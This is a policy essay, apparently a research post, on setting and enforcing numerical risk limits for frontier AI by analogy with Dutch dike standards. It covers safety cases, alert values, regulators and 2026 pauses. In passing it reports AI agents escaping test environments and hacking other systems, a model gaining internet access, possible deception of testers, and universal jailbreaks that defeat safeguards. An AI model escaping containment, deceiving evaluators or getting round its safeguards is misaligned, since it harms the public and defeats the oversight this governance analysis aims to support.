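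The limit in the worked example uses a fixed baseline without AI, so all the risk that AI adds counts towards the total. Even then, safeguards that just meet the requirement in the biological scenario would leave each attempt with a 0.1005 percent chance of success, compared with 0.1 percent without AI. No group of specialists could tell these apart, so the developer would have to estimate the added risk directly instead of subtracting the risk without AI from the risk with it.

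Some companies go further and use a competitor's model as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let it reduce its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the reduction, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would then add little to the risk.

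Whether this reasoning holds depends on whether attackers switch models. Suppose five developers each add a risk of 1 in 5,000 per year, which together equals the limit of 1 in 1,000. One then drops its safeguards, which makes attacks through its model ten times as likely to succeed. If all attackers switch to that model, the total rises to 1 in 100, and the other four can drop their safeguards without raising it further. If attackers keep using the same models as before, the total is 14/5,000, or about 1 in 360, and it reaches 1 in 100 only if the other four also drop their safeguards.

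Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would always know which model is the most dangerous or find it easy to switch. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because every additional user of a poorly protected model adds risk. A company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and even assessing its own is hard.

*marginal risk is bs* argues that marginal accounting shouldn't make much difference, because with three to ten developers, one developer's contribution should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputes this, and its objection is correct when the risk is high. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2 percent. Without one of them it would be 96 percent, so each developer could truthfully say that it added only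 3.2 percentage points. At the low probabilities that a strict limit allows, the total is nearly the sum of the developers' contributions.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable. A regulator could likewise hold each developer responsible for its full risk, whatever the others do. Marginal comparisons would still help in choosing between safeguards, but compliance would depend on the total.

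### A safety case for one share

A developer would have to show that it stays within its share of the risk limit, and test results alone can't show this. It could make the argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which the developer deploys the system, since a model that is safe as a chatbot may be unsafe with access to a company's network.

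The example by Clymer and colleagues shows how the argument could run. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not increase the expected harm from misuse above a threshold, T. In the biological scenario, T would be 1/20,000 × 1,000 deaths, or 0.05 expected deaths per year. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones that it can support with evidence:

- The model adds significant risk only through the scenario under study.
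- The test requests are representative of what real attackers would ask.
- The testers are at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the attackers.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The developer corrects any dangerous weakness within a month.

Clymer and colleagues measure how long testers need to get past the safeguards, rather than counting failures. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model would need ten weeks to reach a given chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another twenty. The attacker then needs thirty weeks for the same chance, and many would give up before that. Specialists estimate how many people would persist for how long, which gives the average chance of success. The developer multiplies this chance by the number of attempts and the damage per success, as in SaferAI's models of cyberattacks. The added risk is the result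 with the assistant minus the result without it, and the developer compares this with T.

The method gets more than a pass or fail from each test, since the time a tester needs to succeed, such as 200 hours, is evidence of how hard the safeguards are to defeat. But the result still depends on guesses about how long attackers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call the method a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that testers can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

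MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that in mature fields the system being assessed cannot subvert the assessment. Clymer and colleagues supported the claim about the model's behaviour in tests partly with the judgement that 2025 models could not deceive testers reliably enough to pass. A developer would have to justify that judgement again for each more capable model.

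A safety case also needs critics. The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 require a colleague who didn't help write the case to write a dissenting report, according to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run, auditors get enough access to check the evidence, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem invalidates the safety argument. These rules make a weak claim harder to overlook, but they don't provide a probability estimate if the case lacks one.

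### An alert value for AI

A Dutch alert value leaves time to reinforce a dike before it passes the legal maximum. For AI, the right distance between the two depends on how fast the risk grows and how long better safeguards take to build. If the risk doubles at a steady rate,

alert value = limit / 2^(time to build safeguards / doubling time)

| Time to build safeguards | Risk doubles every 3 months | Risk doubles every 6 months |
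|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times stricter | 1.1 times stricter |
| 6 months | 4 times stricter | 2 times stricter |
| 12 months | 16 times stricter | 4 times stricter |
| 24 months | 256 times stricter | 16 times stricter |

The growth rates are illustrative. A factor of about three is enough for most Dutch segments because the water rises slowly. A developer that needs a year to secure its computers against theft might need a factor of 16. If its share were 1 in 5,000 per year, its alert value would be 1 in 80,000 per year. Present estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to distinguish these two values.

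A workable alert would therefore have to rely on capabilities and forecasts. Campos and colleagues recommend predicting before training which thresholds a model is likely to cross, based on how test scores have risen with computing power. Developers could then start most of the work on safeguards before the model exists and before a release date puts pressure on the decision. Company frameworks already include buffers between test results and thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that their size varies.

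A late warning leaves little time to act, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI first warned that the model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August 2026, Constantin reported that Astra had come close to the threshold, and two weeks later OpenAI concluded that the model had reached it. Two weeks may be enough to tighten a filter or restrict access, but not to rebuild a company's security.

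Exceeding the alert value should have a fixed consequence, as it does for a dike. Koessler and colleagues suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company could have several thresholds, and that crossing one could require it to notify its board or the regulator, or to test more thoroughly.

Safeguards need their own alert because they can suddenly get worse while the model stays the same. Clymer and colleagues simulated the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example inputs, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold, since attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that responds within a month would be in time, but it would be too late if attackers could cause the same harm within days.

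A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access immediately, but a water board cannot take a weak dike out of use. The developer can therefore set its alert value closer to the limit, provided that it is willing to withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, an alert is useful only before publication, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

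## Who would set an AI risk limit and enforce it

Shares, safety cases and alert values all require an authority that has set a limit and can make developers keep to it. A Dutch water board that neglects a dike endangers its own voters, whereas a company that releases an unsafe AI model keeps the revenue and mostly endangers people who have no say in its decisions, many of them in other countries.

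### Dikes, chemical plants and AI models

Jongejan attributes the differences between Dutch flood and industrial policy partly to the problems they address. Flood protection is a public good because a dike protects everyone behind it, including people who refuse to contribute, and protecting one more resident costs nothing. If payment were voluntary, many residents would wait for their neighbours to pay. The water boards, the oldest dating from the thirteenth century, solved this by taxing everyone, and public bodies still provide the protection themselves.

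The danger from a chemical plant is a by-product of a profitable business. The state sets limits on the risk and decides on permits because there are too many neighbours for them all to agree on a price for it with the owner, and each has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

Frontier AI is closer to the chemical plant. If it were regulated the same way, the state would set the limit and developers would have to show that they met it, so the state would not need to know how to build a safe model. Behrens and Özcan describe a similar division of work in nuclear power, where operators need a licence to build, run or dismantle a plant and all operators in a country follow the same rules.

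Authorities can keep people away from a chemical plant, so a less safe plant can be acceptable if the empty zone around it is wider. But users all over the world can reach an AI model, so the nearest equivalent to distance is restricting who may use it.

The Dutch experience with industrial plants also suggests that risk tends to end up near the legal limit. Jongejan found that owners were reluctant to reduce risk below the limit, and that new buildings nearby often cancelled out any improvements they made. An AI developer that improves its safeguards could likewise release a more capable model, which would bring the risk back up. Legislators should therefore set the limit at a level of risk they are prepared to see reached.

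Enforcing a limit on an existing business can be expensive. The Dutch government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel 65 million euros to move its chlorine production, which ended regular chlorine transport by rail in 2006. AI companies might demand similar compensation if a limit took effect when their customers already depended on a model.

### Who should choose the level

Jongejan uses a model by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock to explain how many people should have to agree to a collective decision. If one person decides, reaching agreement takes no effort, but everyone else may have to live with a decision they oppose. Giving everyone a veto prevents this, but the group may never reach a decision. The best rule minimises the sum of the effort of reaching agreement and the harm from decisions people oppose, and both rise when people want different things. Residents behind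 the same dike want much the same thing from it, but people disagree far more about AI, so neither a company acting alone nor a treaty that needs every country's consent looks attractive.

At present, AI developers mostly set their own risk limits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

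The case for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their models best and can react within hours. Competition can also improve safety, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practices. This may well help good methods spread, but it doesn't give a company any particular right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

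The leading developers do not explicitly claim that right. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but that process would still need a definition of "unacceptable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects disputed judgement calls in any case because the science of risk assessment is still immature. Lifland would still rather have the government make those calls than the companies.

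A specialist regulator could apply one standard to all developers and build up expertise. But it would depend on the companies for information, and its officials would have interests of their own. One theory of bureaucracy predicts that officials exaggerate dangers to get larger budgets, although Jongejan found the evidence for it poor.

A legislature has a stronger mandate but works slowly. Amending the Dutch flood standards takes about a year and a half, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. This delay is a serious objection to writing capability thresholds into law, but it matters less for a risk limit, because the number of deaths a society will risk does not change with each new model. A legislature could set that number and let a regulator revise the technical requirements derived from it.

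Citizens' panels could help choose the limit. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts preferred panels of different stakeholders to governments or companies deciding alone. Ordinary citizens could discuss how much worse extinction is than a disaster from which people recover, a question no calculation can settle, though they could not judge how often a filter fails. Dutch analysts have already used a household survey to value a death in a flood. The panel would be unelected, so politicians would still have to adopt its advice and answer for it.

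### Do military and commercial pressure weaken the limits?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished measuring a risk from deciding to accept it, and thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the measurement. He also observed that autocracies and armies put the total loss to the state first, while democracies also consider the risk to each individual. The Dutch flood standards fit his description of democracies because they combine a limit on individual risk with an economic calculation.

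Khlaaf and West argue that no public body has decided how much AI risk is tolerable. Developers have set their own standards instead, and they justify lenient ones by the need to stay ahead of China. Established safety terms have lost their meaning in the process. For example, a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set beforehand, but Google DeepMind's framework lets the safety case help set the target. Engineers of safety-critical equipment use fixed classes that limit how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The limit is once in 10,000 times in the strictest class and once in 10 in the most lenient. Khlaaf and West found no comparable figures behind companies' promises to prevent "large-scale catastrophe".

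They worry most about military use. A US Defense Department task force tested general AI models for broad capabilities, not for safety in a specific military task. Its work led to a unit for rapid experimentation. Since military and civilian standards influence each other, lower requirements in one field could spread to the other.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising unilateral pauses supports the claim about competitive pressure. Fear of less careful rivals may be a sound reason for one company to drop such a promise, but a competitor's recklessness does not increase the amount of risk the public tolerates.

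Khlaaf and West are less convincing on what AI can do. In 2025 they dismissed many dangerous capabilities as speculative, but in 2026 models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Evaluations of general capabilities therefore reveal relevant dangers, even if they cannot replace a safety assessment for a particular use. These events make it more urgent to settle who decides how much risk is acceptable.

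Their historical contrast is also too simple, because experts, including some with a stake in the outcome, have often proposed the limit. Starr, who had worked to commercialise nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for it of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. In the Netherlands, the engineers of the Delta Commission proposed the level. In both cases, however, a government could reject the proposal. It is easier to defend giving companies discretion over measuring risk and reacting to emergencies than over choosing the limit, because they gain directly from a lenient one.

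### What the authorities could do about a breach

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could pay up to 1.5 billion.

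The AI Act sets no risk limit, so the Commission would have to show that a developer had neglected a duty, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks. It could use a number in the developer's own acceptance criteria as evidence. If the Act itself set a numerical limit, the Commission could use its existing powers to keep a model that exceeded it off the European market, but the developer could still run the model elsewhere.

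The first big test of the Commission's powers may be near. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could act against a product but not against a dangerous experiment that preceded it. It would then need wider powers to enforce a risk limit on everything a developer runs.

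American state law is weaker. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's amended RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $1 million in about five minutes. Neither act creates a licence that officials could withdraw.

California can also penalise a developer for not following its own published framework. A developer that wrote a limit of 1 in 10,000 into its framework and then exceeded it could be fined, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to keep the risk "low". Without a common legal limit, the law therefore gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

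A court could go further than either state. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. At present a judge would have to decide how much risk is unfair. If there were a legal limit, plaintiffs could make the much simpler argument that a company had breached it, because California's unfair competition law also covers unlawful practices.

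Liability normally requires a victim, so if a developer exceeded the limit for a year and nothing went wrong, nobody could claim damages. Jongejan nevertheless favours combining liability with regulation for industrial hazards. Regulators cannot foresee every new danger, and companies may withhold information from them. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that no rule covers.

This incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Spending $300 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk would therefore benefit society but lose the developer money.

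Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. A Dutch government committee recommended it for companies that handle large amounts of dangerous substances. Insurers could charge more for a riskier model, and a developer that exceeded the limit might lose its cover and therefore its permission to operate. But Jongejan found that large floods are hard to insure, partly because one event causes many losses at once. A flaw shared by a million copies of a model would create the same problem, so the state would probably have to cover the largest losses.

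### Who decided to stop in 2026

The year's best-documented pauses were company decisions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. How soon anyone gives that order still depends on the company.

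Although no incident had prompted it, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

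Neither company justified its pause with an estimated probability of harm, so outsiders cannot tell whether either pause should have started earlier or whether the risk was low enough when it ended. Under a numerical limit, a developer would at least have to publish an estimate and explain why it could resume.

The estimated effects are small. Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The company's other research continues during the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table compares its results with Lifland's, which assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout the rapid growth in capabilities.

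| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | 2 months later* | 3.5 to 5 months later* | 126 days later |

*For a period of 60 to 90 days.

Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so a wait slows them only a little. The two sets of results also come from the same model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other independently. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days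 so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, which can be true commercially even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) mentions in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. If he is right, the government can already stop a release, but without a published limit, developers cannot predict when it will.

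### Race pressure and international agreement

Companies have reason to fear that a pause will help their rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to appear more safety-conscious while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers.

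A common limit could ease this pressure, because a company that stopped would know that its competitors had to stop at the same point. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players share the cost of avoiding a climate disaster. When they do not know where the dangerous threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who would prefer to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will contribute enough. Under a legal limit, each AI developer would know what the others had to do, even if no one knew at what point AI becomes catastrophic.

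National law can enforce a risk limit only within one market. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. The two disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to build safe AI, and neither can prove his estimate.

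Any agreement also needs verification. In June 2026 Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was sincere.

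A limit on risk is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors cannot count a probability. Specialists who saw the same private data disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research. Countries would probably find it easier to verify a cap on the computing power used for AI research, which Lifland favours, or a fixed waiting period. A risk limit could help them choose how strict such a measure should be.

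The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a more modest first step. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). None of these is a limit on risk, though disclosure and independent checks would make one easier to enforce. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Waiting for agreement could leave Britain without its own binding AI law for some time.

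### Preparing for failure

Mengesha argues that AI policy concentrates too much on preventing accidents and too little on coping with them. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 100 serious attempts a year and safeguards have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An emergency response that halved the harm from each successful attack would reduce the expected harm as much as raising the safeguards' reliability to 99.5 percent.

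Companies have little reason to invest in such preparations, because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha therefore proposes a public register of crisis plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company could forfeit a bond if it failed to carry out its plan. Here, as with dikes, a public body may have to organise protection that no company will provide.

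How much to spend on protecting what is at risk, rather than on reducing the danger at its source, depends on what each costs. Jongejan gives the example of a neighbour who values the danger from a plant at $100. A $25 safety device at the plant would reduce this to $40, but so would strengthening the neighbour's house for $5. Similarly, fixing a flaw in widely used software may be cheaper than trying to stop every AI model from exploiting it. For Dutch floods, strong dikes cost less than restricting where people live or maintaining a very large emergency service. Jongejan concludes that a weak emergency response does not always need strengthening if prevention is strong.

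A limit on risk can take both prevention and response into account. An AI limit could permit more frequent safeguard failures where a response reliably reduces the harm, just as the Dutch standards allow for evacuation. The regulator would first have to make sure that the response worked, as the islanders of Schiermonnikoog are asking the Dutch government to do. The limit could not be relaxed for extinction, since no emergency service could respond afterwards. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come first for risks of that kind.
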